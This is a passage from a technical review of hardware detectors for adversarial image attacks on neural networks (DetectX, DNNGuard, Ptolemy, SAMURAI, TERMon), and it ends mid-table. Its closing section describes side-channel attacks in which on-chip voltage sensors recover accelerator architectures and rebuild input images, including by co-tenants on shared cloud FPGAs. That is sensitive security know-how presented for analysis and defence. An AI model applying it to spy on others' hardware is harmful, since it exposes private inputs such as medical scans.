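If clean and adversarial images are measured one group after the other, drift in the readings can make a useless detector look excellent. Suppose a board processes 10,000 clean images while its memory use rises from 4 to 6 gigabytes, and then 10,000 adversarial images while it rises from 6 to 8. A classifier can separate the two groups perfectly by checking whether memory use is above 6 gigabytes. It would do just as well if the second group were a copy of the first.

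Bouhlal and Brust solved this by interleaving the images, so that the board processed each clean image and all its altered versions before moving on to the next. They also cleared temporary data from memory after each inference. Any warming or memory growth over the several days of the experiment then affected all kinds of image almost equally. The hardware scores in the table come from this procedure. Bouhlal and Brust give no scores for the original order, so the size of the false signal is unknown.

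Eight of the ten hardware accuracies were slightly below 50%, and interleaving may explain this too. A clean image and its altered copies were processed close together, at almost the same temperature and memory use. If the clean image was in the training set and a copy was in the test set, a classifier that had memorised those conditions would label the copy clean. But the lowest accuracy was 48.4%, so much of the shortfall could be chance.

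Zoppi and Ceccarelli alternated between clean and adversarial blocks because their GPU started at about 30 °C and could exceed 60 °C. Alternating prevents a slow rise in temperature from correlating with the labels over the whole experiment. It doesn't remove differences between one 15-second block and the next, which a detector could still learn because the split was shuffled.

A stricter experiment would interleave single images in a random order, since a fixed order could mean that each kind of image is measured under different conditions. It would also include a second copy of the clean images, labelled as an attack. If a detector could distinguish the copy from the originals with accuracy clearly above 50%, the difference would have to come from the measurement procedure. For a slow sensor that needs a long stream of images, the experimenters could randomise the order of short blocks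 instead and keep each block entirely in either the training set or the test set.

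## DetectX: column currents in analogue crossbar arrays

In *DetectX*, Moitra and Panda (2021) retrained the network to make adversarial inputs change the hardware's signal more, whereas the detectors described so far use the signal as it is. They designed the system for an analogue accelerator, in which electric currents carry the results of the network's multiplications.

### Multiplying with voltages and conductances

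A crossbar is a grid of row and column wires with a memory device at each crossing. The devices are often memristors, such as resistive memory (RRAM) or phase-change memory, which have a programmable conductance that they keep without power. Some designs use ferroelectric transistors (FeFETs) in the same way.

To run a layer, the chip applies each input as a voltage Vᵢ to row i. The conductance Gᵢⱼ where row i meets column j represents a weight. By Ohm's law, the device passes a current of GᵢⱼVᵢ, and the column wire adds up the currents from all its devices:

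Iⱼ = Σᵢ GᵢⱼVᵢ

The crossbar multiplies a vector by a matrix in one step, without moving the weights out of memory. Converters then digitize the column currents. A conductance can't be negative, so designers often use a second device for a negative weight and subtract its current.

Here is a two-by-two example, with weights in microsiemens:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 20 | 40 |
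| Row 2 | 20 | −40 |

Column 1 adds two neighbouring pixels, and column 2 subtracts the second from the first. If both pixels are at 0.20 volts, the column currents are 8 and 0 microamps, and their magnitudes add up to 8. Suppose an attacker raises the first pixel to 0.21 volts and lowers the second to 0.19. Column 1 still carries 8 microamps, but column 2 now carries 40 × 0.21 − 40 × 0.19 = 0.8. Changing each pixel by 5% has therefore raised the sum by 10%, to 8.8 microamps.

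The sum can also fall. If the clean pixels were at 0.22 and 0.18 volts, as at the edge of an object, the sum would be 9.6 microamps, and moving them to 0.21 and 0.19 volts would reduce it to 8.8 microamps. But large parts of most photographs are smooth, so small scattered changes usually create more contrast between neighbouring pixels than they remove.

### One number per image

DetectX uses this sum of current magnitudes as its signal. For CIFAR-10, the monitored network's first layer applies 128 filters at 32 × 32 positions. The detector adds the magnitudes of all 131,072 outputs to get a single number for the image.

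Moitra and Panda found that the sums were higher for adversarial images, and attribute this to the added perturbation. The formula in their explanation doesn't show the effect, because it takes the magnitude of each product before adding. Applied to the example's pixels, it gives 24 microamps whether they are clean or perturbed. The circuit they describe takes the magnitude of each column's total, as the example does.

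The detector reads only the first layer and doesn't use the predicted class, so the class-mismatch hypothesis can't explain how it works. The first layer processes only small patches of pixels, before the network has computed a class. DetectX probably responds to noise in the image, whether or not the noise fools the network. Consistent with this, it also detected patches of random Gaussian noise, which Moitra and Panda count as a success. A defender might disagree if the detector also flagged a grainy photograph taken in dim light.

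### Training the network to separate the sums

In an ordinary network, the clean and adversarial sums overlap too much for reliable detection, so Moitra and Panda train the network in two phases.

Phase 1 starts from a network trained normally and uses equal numbers of clean images and strong PGD examples. If S is the first layer's sum for an image, the loss is

L = β · L_CE + y(S − λₐ)² + (1 − y)(S − λ_c)²

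where y is 1 for adversarial images and 0 for clean ones. The targets are λₐ = 0.6 for adversarial sums and λ_c = 0.1 for clean ones. L_CE is the usual classification loss, but β is only about 10⁻⁶, so this phase almost ignores whether the network labels images correctly. It turns the first layer into filters that respond strongly to adversarial noise and weakly to clean images.

Phase 2 freezes the first layer to preserve the separation and repairs the classifier by adversarially training the remaining layers on clean images and weak PGD examples. This training also helps the network classify adversarial images that the detector misses.

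Moitra and Panda tried weak, moderate and strong attacks in phase 1, and the strong ones gave the best detection at every attack strength tested. The paper's text gives the maximum change in this phase as 16/255, but its table of results gives 32/255, or an eighth of the brightness range.

DetectX is full co-design, because it changes the network's weights to make a hardware measurement informative. Unlike EMShepherd and AdvScan, it can only be used by someone who can retrain the model and has examples of attacks to train on.

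### Adders and a lookup table

The detector is a small digital circuit placed after the converters. The crossbar's 128 columns share 16 converters, so reading every column takes eight cycles per position, or 8,192 cycles for the whole image. Sixteen adders accumulate the magnitudes, and further adders combine the 16 totals into one.

The circuit then looks up this sum in a table that lists the probability that an input is clean. To fill the table, the designer runs clean images and moderately strong PGD copies of them through the network and counts how many of each produce a given sum:

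P(clean) = n_clean / (n_clean + n_adversarial)

To make the final decision, the circuit draws a random number and accepts the input if the number is below P(clean). An input with a P(clean) of 0.1 therefore has a 10% chance of acceptance. If the circuit draws a new number each time, an attacker who submits that input seven times has a 52% chance of getting it accepted at least once. A fixed threshold would remove this weakness.

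The table also assumes that half of all inputs are adversarial, so a sum that is equally common among clean and adversarial images has an entry of 0.5. If only 1% of inputs in deployment are adversarial, an input with that sum is 99% likely to be clean, but the circuit still rejects it half the time.

### Detection scores and lost accuracy

Moitra and Panda tested CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes) and TinyImageNet (64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes), each with a different network. These are the AUC scores:

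| Attack | Maximum change | Step size | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16/255 | – | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| FGSM | 32/255 | – | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 2/255 | 0.895 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 4/255 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| PGD | 16/255 | 4/255 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PGD | 32/255 | 8/255 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

According to the abstract, the AUC is above 0.95 for strong attacks. This is true for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not for FGSM on TinyImageNet, even with a maximum change of 32/255.

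The step size mattered as well as the maximum change. On TinyImageNet, 59.4% of PGD examples with a limit of 8/255 and steps of 2/255 both escaped the detector and fooled the network. With steps of 4/255, only 12.4% did. Larger steps may leave more noise in the image, but this can't be the whole explanation, because on a different CIFAR-10 network DetectX scored 1.00 against PGD with the same limit, much smaller steps of 0.5/255 and at least 40 iterations.

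DetectX causes a large drop in accuracy on clean images. Moitra and Panda count a clean image as a success only if the network classifies it correctly and the detector accepts it. By this measure, accuracy fell from 87% to 80.1% on CIFAR-10, from 60.2% to 50.1% on CIFAR-100, and from 53.5% to 42.2% on TinyImageNet. On TinyImageNet, the system loses about one in five of the clean images that an ordinary network gets right. Moitra and Panda don't report how much of the drop comes from false alarms and how much comes from retraining.

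Moitra and Panda also say DetectX is immune to attacks on the detector because it contains no neural network. They don't test this, and gradient descent can change the sum, as it does in phase 1.

### The energy claim

The paper reports that DetectX uses 10 to 25 times less energy than two earlier detectors, one by Metzen and colleagues and the other from *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (Sterneck, Moitra and Panda, 2021). Both earlier detectors attach a small neural network to the main one.

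A large advantage is plausible because the first layer for CIFAR-10 performs 27 multiplications per output, and DetectX adds only about one addition per output. The paper reports that the circuit uses 2.68 nanojoules per image. Almost all of this, 2.52 nanojoules, is for accumulating the magnitudes, which takes 131,072 additions at 19.2 femtojoules each.

But 19.2 femtojoules is the energy of an 8-bit addition, and each of the 16 adders sums 8,192 values of up to 127, which takes 20 bits. If an adder's energy is proportional to its width, the circuit would use about 6.5 nanojoules, and its advantage would shrink to roughly 4 to 10 times. Discarding low-order bits would avoid the need for wider adders but make the sum less precise.

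The comparison covers only the energy the detectors themselves use. A detector can also save energy by stopping the network once it rejects an input. Sterneck and colleagues found that this saving grows with the share of adversarial inputs, so it would be small when attacks are rare.

### What the simulation leaves out

Moitra and Panda tested DetectX in simulation and did not build or measure a chip. They simulated the crossbars with Neurosim, a software platform that estimates the accuracy, energy and delay of crossbar accelerators. They simulated the detector with a model of 32-nanometre transistors, and trained the networks and generated the attacks in ordinary software.

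In a preliminary test that used Neurosim to simulate variation in conductance, detection was worse with RRAM and FeFETs than with conventional SRAM memory cells, which vary very little. Smaller crossbars and a wider gap between the RRAM's highest and lowest conductance improved detection. But Moitra and Panda assumed no variation in the main experiments, so the scores in the table are for ideal devices.

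In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024), Lammie, Büchel and colleagues ran a CIFAR-10 network on an IBM phase-change chip. Attacks were less effective on the chip than on a digital accelerator. They attribute this to the chip's noise, which includes programming noise, introduced once when the chip stores its weights, and read noise, which changes with every use.

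The same noise would make DetectX's sum less reliable. Read noise should largely average out over 131,072 outputs, although it may raise the sum slightly for every image. Programming noise is harder to average out, because the first layer has only 3,456 weights and uses each at about a thousand positions. Two chips with the same network could therefore give different sums for the same image, and each might need its own lookup table.

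### Drift could hide attacks

Conductance also changes with time. Bhattacharjee, Moitra and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Role and Limits of Batchnorm Optimization to Mitigate Diverse Hardware-noise*, a later paper from the same group, model this drift as

G(T) = G₀ · (T/T₀)^(−ν)

where T is the time since programming and T₀ is one second. They set ν to 0.04 for RRAM and phase-change memory and to 0.1 for FeFETs. After a day, the first two would keep 63% of their conductance and the FeFETs 32%. The sum of currents would shrink by the same factor.

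Suppose the detector's threshold is 0.35, halfway between the training targets of 0.1 and 0.6. An adversarial image whose sum starts at 0.6 would fall below the threshold after about eight days if ν = 0.04, or in under four minutes if ν = 0.1. The sums for clean images would fall further below the threshold, so the defender would see fewer false alarms and might not notice that detection had failed.

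Conductance drifts upwards in some devices. *VeRA+* (2026) uses a model of RRAM in which the average conductance slowly rises and the spread around it grows, with a further variation of about 5% between devices. A detector would need recalibrating for the type of memory in the chip.

Engineers can already partly correct for this drift. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019) describes a chip that periodically applies a known voltage to all rows, adds up the currents from a few columns and rescales its outputs to compensate. *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (2023) describes a similar method that uses known test inputs and compares the total output magnitude with its value just after programming. That total is almost the same quantity as DetectX's signal, so this method should correct a uniform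 drift if the rescaling happens before the detector.

One scaling factor can't correct devices that drift at different rates. According to *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (2022), this is why the chip's errors grow over time even after rescaling. In the two-by-two example, suppose the two devices in column 2 have drift exponents of 0.03 and 0.05. After a day, their conductances are 28.4 and 22.7 microsiemens instead of 40 each. Two equal pixels at 0.20 volts then produce about 1.2 microamps in column 2 instead of zero. That is more than the 0.8 microamps the attacker's perturbation caused, so a clean image could look adversarial.

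Compensating for noise can restore the network's accuracy without restoring the detector. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compensate by retuning batch normalisation, a digital step that rescales each layer's outputs. With one type of phase-change memory, this brought a CIFAR-10 network to 86.8% accuracy, close to its original 88.6%. But DetectX reads the outputs before that step, so its sums would still be wrong.

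Better devices would reduce these problems. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) reports phase-change devices with much less drift and read noise, though it notes that changes in ambient temperature also alter conductance.

### The same signal without a crossbar

DetectX sums digital values after the converters, so ordinary software could compute the same sum from the first layer's outputs. The group's follow-up papers used software. In *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022) trained a separate network of three small convolutional layers to give adversarial images a higher average output magnitude. This detector needs no access to the classifier and leaves the classifier's weights unchanged.

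Their comparison also covers weaker attacks. Against PGD with a limit of 4/255, DetectX's AUC was 0.88 on CIFAR-10, 0.64 on CIFAR-100 and 0.56 (little better than guessing) on TinyImageNet. The new detector scored 0.97 or 0.98 on all three. For PGD at 16/255, the comparison seems unfair to DetectX, because its DetectX scores match those in the original paper for the weaker 8/255 attack.

*RobustEdge* (Moitra, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) adapts the separate detector for small digital devices. It uses "energy" to mean the average output magnitude, not the hardware's energy use. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, the detector took 0.3 milliseconds when the first layer was enough and 1.3 milliseconds when it needed all three.

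These later detectors also show the limits of a noise-based signal. On CIFAR-100, the 2022 version scored 0.98 for Gaussian noise but only about 0.79 for C&W. It scored 0.5 against the fast adaptive boundary attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Moitra and colleagues explain that such a small perturbation barely changes the average magnitude.

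## DNNGuard, Ptolemy and SAMURAI: detectors built into the accelerator

DetectX needs only a few adders behind the first layer. DNNGuard, Ptolemy and SAMURAI are designs for digital accelerators that include circuits that can read activations throughout the network while it runs. DNNGuard runs a second neural network beside the main one, Ptolemy traces which neurons led to the prediction, and SAMURAI summarises each layer with counters.

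A circuit inside the accelerator can read each activation's exact value and position in the layer, which a probe or a resistor cannot. Defenders who cannot change the chip can use physical measurements instead. The on-chip designs therefore give some idea of how well detection could work without measurement noise.

### DNNGuard: two networks on one accelerator

Many software detectors are neural networks that run in addition to the network they protect, called the target network. A device with one accelerator has to run the two in turn, which delays every answer, and a second accelerator adds cost. *DNNGuard* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, ASPLOS 2020) presents an accelerator that runs both networks at once and divides its resources between them. A processor core on the same chip handles operations that the accelerator doesn't support.

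An accelerator consists of many processing elements, which multiply and add. *DNNGuard* puts switches at each element's input and output so that the element can work for either network. The accelerator can regroup its on-chip memory banks as needed. The detection network can read the target network's intermediate results without copying them to another bank. Status registers show whether a bank is full or empty and whether the last read or write has finished, which prevents one network from reading data before the other has written it.

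A scheduler monitors these registers and assigns processing elements and memory to each network. Before deployment, a compiler searches for a good way to divide these resources by trying different numbers of processing elements, finding a suitable amount of memory for each number, and estimating the running time.

Suppose the target network takes 10 milliseconds with the whole accelerator and the detection network takes 4. If the designer permanently assigns three quarters of the processing elements to the target network and the rest to the detection network, they take 13.3 and 16 milliseconds, and the device must wait for the slower one. The best split would finish both in 14 milliseconds, but it depends on the two networks, which the chip's designer may not know in advance.

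Wang and colleagues built their design from a RISC-V processor core and NVDLA, NVIDIA's open accelerator design. They tested it with six target networks and three detection networks. On average, it was 1.42 times as fast as a baseline that had a large and a small NVDLA side by side, with the same total number of processing elements and amount of on-chip memory. Dynamic allocation improved performance by about 18.4%, and faster data sharing improved it by 32.1%. These gains would multiply to 56%, more than the overall 42%, so they must partly overlap. The scheduler and the circuits that manage memory and processing elements use about 9.9% of the power.

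The speedup compares two ways of running a detector, so it doesn't measure how much slower the chip is than one without a detector. In the example, even a perfect division adds 4 milliseconds to a 10-millisecond inference. DNNGuard is also a platform, so its detection rate is that of the detection network the owner installs. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) followed it with sDNNGuard, which adds support for sparse networks.

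*HASI (2021)* criticises the overhead of DNNGuard's dedicated classifier, and instead injects noise into the target network during inference to tell adversarial inputs from benign ones. Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *DNNShield*, take a similar approach. Their accelerator runs a version of the network with randomly chosen parts removed and compares its output with that of the complete network. How much it removes depends on how confident the prediction is. The detection rate was 86% for VGG16 and 88% for ResNet50. This approach needs no second network, but the extra runs still make inference on the special accelerator take 1.53 to 2 times as long as without protection. For a software version on a GPU, *DNNShield* gives an overhead of 15 to 25 times.

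### Ptolemy: the path to a prediction

*Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu et al., 2020) compares a neural network to an ordinary program. Just as an input makes a program execute a particular sequence of code blocks, an image makes a network reach its prediction through a particular set of neurons. Ptolemy applies the class-mismatch hypothesis directly to these neurons.

Ptolemy starts at the last layer, where the only important neuron is the one for the predicted class. Its value n is the total of many products, each a weight times an activation from the layer before. Ptolemy sorts these products and selects the smallest set K that accounts for at least a fraction θ of the total:

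Σᵢ∈K wᵢaᵢ ≥ θ · n

Suppose n is 1.0 and the products are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and −0.05. With θ = 0.5, the neurons behind the two largest products are important, and with θ = 0.9, so is the neuron behind the third largest. Ptolemy then repeats the selection for each important neuron, layer by layer, back to the first layer.

The result is an activation path, a string of bits in which a 1 marks an important neuron. Even with θ = 0.9, generally fewer than 5% of neurons are important. To build the stored path for a class, the defender runs training images through the network and marks every neuron that appears in the path of at least one correctly classified image. This path changes little after about 100 images. Leaving out misclassified images avoids a weakness of EMShepherd, whose profile for shirts also includes coats that the network mistook for shirts.

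This works only if class paths differ. In AlexNet, an eight-layer network, the paths for ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes were 36.2% similar on average. In ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the average was 61.2%, probably because CIFAR-10 has classes that are more alike, such as cats and dogs.

At run time, Ptolemy compares the input's path with the class path for the predicted label and computes a similarity score from the neurons they share. A random forest classifier with 100 decision trees then determines whether to flag the input. The forest needs only about 2,000 operations, so nearly all the overhead comes from extracting the path.

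### Detection with exact activations

Gan and colleagues tested Ptolemy with FGSM, DeepFool, C&W and two other attacks, on test sets with equal numbers of benign and adversarial images. For AlexNet on ImageNet, the average AUC was 0.94 with θ = 0.5. It was 0.86 with θ = 0.1, which leaves out too many relevant neurons, and 0.91 with θ = 0.9, which makes the class paths overlap more.

As with AdvScan, the result is surprising because AlexNet labels only 55% of ImageNet images correctly. If the benign images were a random sample and the detector couldn't tell misclassified ones from adversarial ones, the AUC could not exceed about 0.78 (0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.5). Gan and colleagues define an adversarial example as starting from a correctly classified image, so they may have used only correctly classified images for the benign half too. If they didn't, misclassified benign images must produce less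 unusual paths than adversarial images do.

Ptolemy uses exact activations, but its AUC against C&W on CIFAR-10 was 0.96, so it did not separate adversarial from clean images perfectly. AdvScan, a power-trace detector, used a narrow band of one noisy trace and missed only ten of about 90,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images. AdvScan's method could be better, but the gap is another reason to check whether something other than the network's activity helped it.

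On AlexNet, Ptolemy detected the mismatch almost as well from paths through the last three layers as from paths through all eight, but less well from the last layer alone. This fits Paul and Zuzak's finding of a strong signal near the output, although a detector that reads only the last layer, as AdvScan does, may miss useful evidence from the two layers before it.

### Making path extraction cheap

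A simple software version of Ptolemy adds 15.4 times the normal inference time on AlexNet and 50.7 times on ResNet50. It has to store every product until the network finishes, which takes 9 to 420 times as much memory as normal inference, and then sort many of them. Gan and colleagues reduce this cost in several ways:

- **Absolute thresholds.** The circuit compares each product with a fixed number φ as soon as it is available and stores a single bit, so it doesn't have to store and sort the products.
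- **Forward extraction.** The circuit selects the neurons with the largest outputs in each layer as soon as that layer finishes. The accelerator can then compute the next layer at the same time.
- **Fewer layers.** The circuit extracts the path only from the last few layers.
- **Recomputation.** Fewer than 5% of the stored products are ever needed, so the accelerator can discard them all and recompute the few that belong to important neurons.

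The compiler reorders the instructions so that extraction overlaps with inference where possible. It can also overlap two steps within a layer, sorting the products for one neuron while adding up those for another. The hardware adds a comparator to each multiplier. It also adds two sorting units that handle 16 numbers each, a circuit that merges the sorted lists, and 96 kilobytes of memory. A small microcontroller sends out the instructions and runs the random forest.

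These are the latency and energy of the four variants, relative to inference without detection:

| Variant | AlexNet latency | AlexNet energy | ResNet18 latency | ResNet18 energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BwCu: backward, fraction θ | 12.3× | 7.7× | 195.4× | 105.9× |
| Hybrid: backward, φ in the first half, θ in the second | 1.7× | 1.4× | 47.3× | 36.1× |
| BwAb: backward, threshold φ | 1.2× | 1.1× | 3.2× | 2.0× |
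| FwAb: forward, threshold φ | 1.02× | 1.16× | 2.1× | similar to BwAb |

The runtime overhead of "as low as 2%" in Ptolemy's abstract is for the FwAb variant on AlexNet. FwAb more than doubles the latency of ResNet18, which has more layers and a higher share of important neurons. It is also less accurate than the backward variants. On AlexNet, its AUC was 0.03 below that of EP, an earlier detector that also uses class-specific neurons, while the backward variants scored up to 0.02 above EP. One likely reason is that forward extraction selects neurons by their output alone, even if the next layer gives that output little weight.

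For AlexNet, BwCu with only the last three layers is a better compromise. Latency and energy are each about 1.1 times those of normal inference, and accuracy is almost the same as with a path through the whole network. Gan and colleagues report similar trends for ResNet18 but don't give the figures.

The added circuits increase the accelerator's area by 5.2% (0.08 square millimetres), and three quarters of the increase is memory. Gan and colleagues designed the circuits in detail and estimated their size and power with standard chip-design tools and a 15-nanometre cell library. The latency and energy figures come from a cycle-by-cycle simulation of the accelerator that uses these estimates, not from a manufactured chip.

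### An attack on the activation path

Gan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how Ptolemy works. A path consists of yes-or-no decisions, so it has no useful gradient for an attack to follow. They therefore made the attack imitate the activations instead. It picks a benign image xₜ from another class and searches for a perturbation δ that minimises

Σᵢ ‖zᵢ(x + δ) − zᵢ(xₜ)‖²

where zᵢ stands for all the activations in layer i. The attack tries this with five images from different classes and keeps the closest match.

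Detection became less accurate as the attack matched more layers, but Gan and colleagues conclude that Ptolemy still defends against it. The attack always fooled the classifier, but its perturbations could be any size. The mean squared change averaged 0.007, which is a typical change of about 21 brightness levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The attacker here tries to match more than necessary, since Gan and colleagues call identical activations a "sufficient but not necessary condition" for an identical path. With absolute thresholds, each product only has to fall on the right side of φ. An attacker could replace the hard threshold with a steep but smooth curve and optimise the path directly. Gan and colleagues leave better search methods to future work, so their test doesn't rule this out.

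### SAMURAI: totals for each layer

Ptolemy records which neurons are important, whereas SAMURAI mainly records how many are active and how strongly. *Runtime Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Accelerators Using Performance Counters* (Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia, 2025) proposes SAMURAI's counters, which are similar to those in ordinary processors but designed for neural networks. They record the number and share of zero activations in each layer, and the average, largest and smallest activations in dense layers. They also record entropy, throughput and the number of operations. An on-chip classifier called TANTO uses these values to decide whether the input is adversarial. If so, the chip can alert the user or stop the operation.

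Several of these values are redundant. The share of zeros is the number of zeros divided by the layer's fixed size. Operation counts usually contain no information about the input, because the network's architecture fixes them. A convolutional layer that applies 128 filters at 32 × 32 positions, with 27 multiplications each time, performs 3,538,944 multiplications for every image. The count varies only if the hardware skips zeros and counts just the multiplications it performs. Even then, it mostly duplicates the zero counts. Dividing a fixed operation count by the running time gives operations per second, which adds no information beyond throughput.

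The experiments used ResNet, VGG and AlexNet on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Rahaman and colleagues generated a DeepFool version of each test image, collected the counter values for both versions, and trained TANTO to tell them apart. They report accuracy of up to 97%. The test also used DeepFool, so the result doesn't show whether TANTO would detect PGD, C&W or an attack it wasn't trained on.

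DeepFool may be especially easy to detect with these values, because its examples barely cross the decision boundary and the two leading classes have almost the same score. The paper's entropy formula measures how evenly the network spreads probability over the classes:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For two classes, a prediction with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.08 bits, while an even split has an entropy of 1 bit. A program could detect this difference from the network's output alone, without hardware counters. A C&W attack with a large κ would produce a confident prediction and remove this difference. Testing TANTO without the entropy value would show how much the detector depends on it.

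Throughput raises a different concern. In the paper's procedure, the network processes all the clean images first, then each adversarial image right after DeepFool generates it. Running DeepFool keeps the processor busy, which could itself change the measured throughput. TANTO might then detect that change instead of the effect of the adversarial image, a problem similar to the warm-up effect in the DLR study.

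In these experiments, Rahaman and colleagues implemented the counters in software, using hook functions that a neural-network library calls after each layer to pass on its activations. They present a design for the counter block and its memory but give no area estimate from chip-design tools. They describe the overhead as "moderate" and report monitoring time as a share of the combined time for inference and monitoring, which understates the slowdown. For example, if monitoring adds 1 millisecond to a 4-millisecond inference, its share is 20% but the slowdown is 25%.

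### Two monitors from 2026

*TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) tested similar values with a stricter limit on false alarms. Its monitor uses eight features: the mean and standard deviation of the input, the mean activation and share of zeros in the first convolutional layer, the largest activation in a dense layer, and three measures of the output's confidence, including entropy. The monitor stores each feature's normal range for every class and flags an input if any feature falls outside its range for the predicted class.

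On CIFAR-10, these features could not reliably detect successful FGSM or PGD examples at a false-positive rate of 1%, because the ranges have to be very wide. Spreading that 1% over eight features, each with an upper and a lower limit, leaves 0.0625% for each limit, or about three of every 5,000 benign images of a class. An adversarial image is therefore detected only if at least one feature is extreme, and an unusual combination of ordinary values isn't enough. The simplified hardware encoding didn't cause the failure, since it makes exactly the same decisions as the unsimplified ranges.

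This is evidence against relying on coarse totals, but it doesn't directly contradict SAMURAI's result. TANTO learns from adversarial examples and can combine values from many layers, and its test used a different attack. The scores also measure different things. If a detector misclassifies clean and adversarial images at the same rate, 97% accuracy means a 3% false-positive rate, three times TERMon's limit.

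Totals can also miss a mismatch that a path would show. Suppose images of sandals and trousers each leave 60% of a layer's neurons at zero, but not the same 60%. A zero counter gives the same reading for both, even though their paths may hardly overlap. Ptolemy needs more memory and computation to capture this extra detail.

TERMon was much better at detecting damaged weights than adversarial images. Damaged weights affect every inference until someone restores them, so the monitor can combine flags over time, whereas it has only one chance to detect a single adversarial image. If damage raised the flag rate from 1% to 30%, 20 inferences would produce six flags on average instead of 0.2. The circuit is small, and on an FPGA it makes its decision in two clock cycles without using any of the chip's dedicated memory blocks or multipliers.

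*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) uses an extended version of SAMURAI's counters to detect attackers who flip bits in the stored weights. It reports detection accuracy of up to 98% for vision models and 74% to 95% for language models. These figures are weak evidence of how well the counters detect adversarial images, because altered weights can disrupt every inference. The paper is more useful for estimating SAMURAI's overhead. A synthesised 28-nanometre version of the monitoring circuits adds less than 4% to the area, less than 3% to the energy and about 10% to the inference time, or about 6% in a faster setting. SAMURAI's overhead could differ, because BARE-AI computes additional statistics and uses a different classifier.

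### Area, delay and access

| | DNNGuard | Ptolemy | SAMURAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added hardware | management circuits use 9.9% of power | 5.2% more area | under 4% more area for BARE-AI's related circuits |
| Added delay | depends on the detection network | 2% to more than 190 times the inference time | "moderate"; about 10% for BARE-AI |
| What the defender prepares | a trained detection network | class paths and a random forest | counter values from clean and DeepFool images |
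| Basis of the results | implementation from RISC-V and NVDLA | circuit design and simulation | software hooks |

All three designs could withhold a prediction until the detector has finished, as AdvScan does in its gated mode, because the detector is on the same chip that makes the prediction, but the wait varies greatly. When the network finishes, Ptolemy's FwAb variant has only the last layer's extraction and the random forest left to run, while its BwCu variant is just starting extraction. If ResNet18 took 10 milliseconds, BwCu's decision would arrive after about two seconds, too late for a car approaching a stop sign. DNNGuard's detection network can run alongside the target network, so the wait depends mainly on how much of the accelerator the scheduler allocates to it.

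The designs also need more cooperation than an external probe does. Ptolemy's compiler has to add path-extraction instructions to the network's program, so a supplier who sells a locked program would have to include them. SAMURAI's counters could read activations without changing the program, but generating DeepFool examples requires the network's gradients, which normally means having its weights. DNNGuard may need the least help if its detection network uses only the input image. If it uses intermediate activations, someone has to train it on activations from that target network.

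The chip's designer has to cooperate too, because the owner of a finished chip can't add sorting units or counters. An FPGA is an exception if the owner controls its configuration and has enough spare logic. A defender who buys a closed camera module has to measure its power line instead.

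## The same leakage exposes the model and its inputs

Anyone who can measure a module's power line, whether defender or attacker, gets a record of what the module computes. A detector based on class mismatch needs traces that differ between classes, so those traces must reveal something about the input's class, which for a medical scan may be the diagnosis. EMShepherd's segment classifiers predicted the type of clothing in an image with up to 70% accuracy from the trace alone.

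In the doctoral thesis *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (Karlsruhe Institute of Technology), Meyers (2026) uses voltage measurements from FPGA accelerators both to recover secrets and to monitor the accelerators for unusual inputs and faults.

### Voltage sensors inside the chip

An FPGA's own circuits can record a trace without a probe. All the circuits on the chip share power wiring, so a busy accelerator also lowers the supply voltage of its neighbours, which slows their logic gates. A time-to-digital converter (TDC) measures this slowdown. It sends a clock edge through an adjustable delay and then down a chain of identical elements, and after a fixed time it records how many elements the edge has passed.

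Suppose the TDC takes its reading after 5 nanoseconds, the adjustable delay takes 4.36 nanoseconds and each element takes 20 picoseconds. The edge then passes 32 elements. If a voltage dip slows every gate by 1%, the edge passes only 29. Calibration sets the delay so that the edge normally stops near the middle of the chain, which leaves room for the reading to rise or fall.

A TDC consists of ordinary programmable logic, so either a defender or an attacker can add one without buying equipment. If several cloud customers share an FPGA, one of them can build a sensor in their own region of the chip and record leakage from another customer's accelerator.

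### Recovering the architecture

Accelerators often have too few processing elements to compute a whole layer at once, so they reuse the same elements in several rounds, which FPGA designers call folding. A layer of 64 neurons on 16 elements takes four rounds. Each round uses as many elements as an unfolded layer of 16 neurons, so an attacker who relies on power draw can misjudge the layer's size.

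Meyers trained a classifier on unfolded layers of three sizes, and it identified the size of folded layers on a second board only 44% of the time. When Meyers recovered the folding first, a specialised classifier identified the size of every layer with fourfold folding. It only had to choose between 16, 20, 32 and 64 neurons, so an attacker who doesn't know the possible sizes would have a harder task. Folding recovery was at least 93% accurate at temperatures from 0 to 70 °C.

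In *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) recovered the folding and the number of bits per value with more than 95% accuracy. Averaging four traces made the recovery complete. They also chose from a known list of eight versions of the accelerator.

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) surveys attacks on other hardware that recovered network architectures from processor caches and convolutional weights from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions. Another attack in the survey predicts a network's output class from its running time, which varies because the network skips multiplications by zero.

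### Rebuilding images from voltage

To recover inputs, Meyers trained a generative network on known images and their voltage traces from one board. The generator then rebuilt unseen images from traces alone, in most tests using traces from a second board. To score the results, the thesis classifies the rebuilt images with the original type of network and counts the correct labels. These are the better scores of two versions of the generator:

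| Test | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on rebuilt images |
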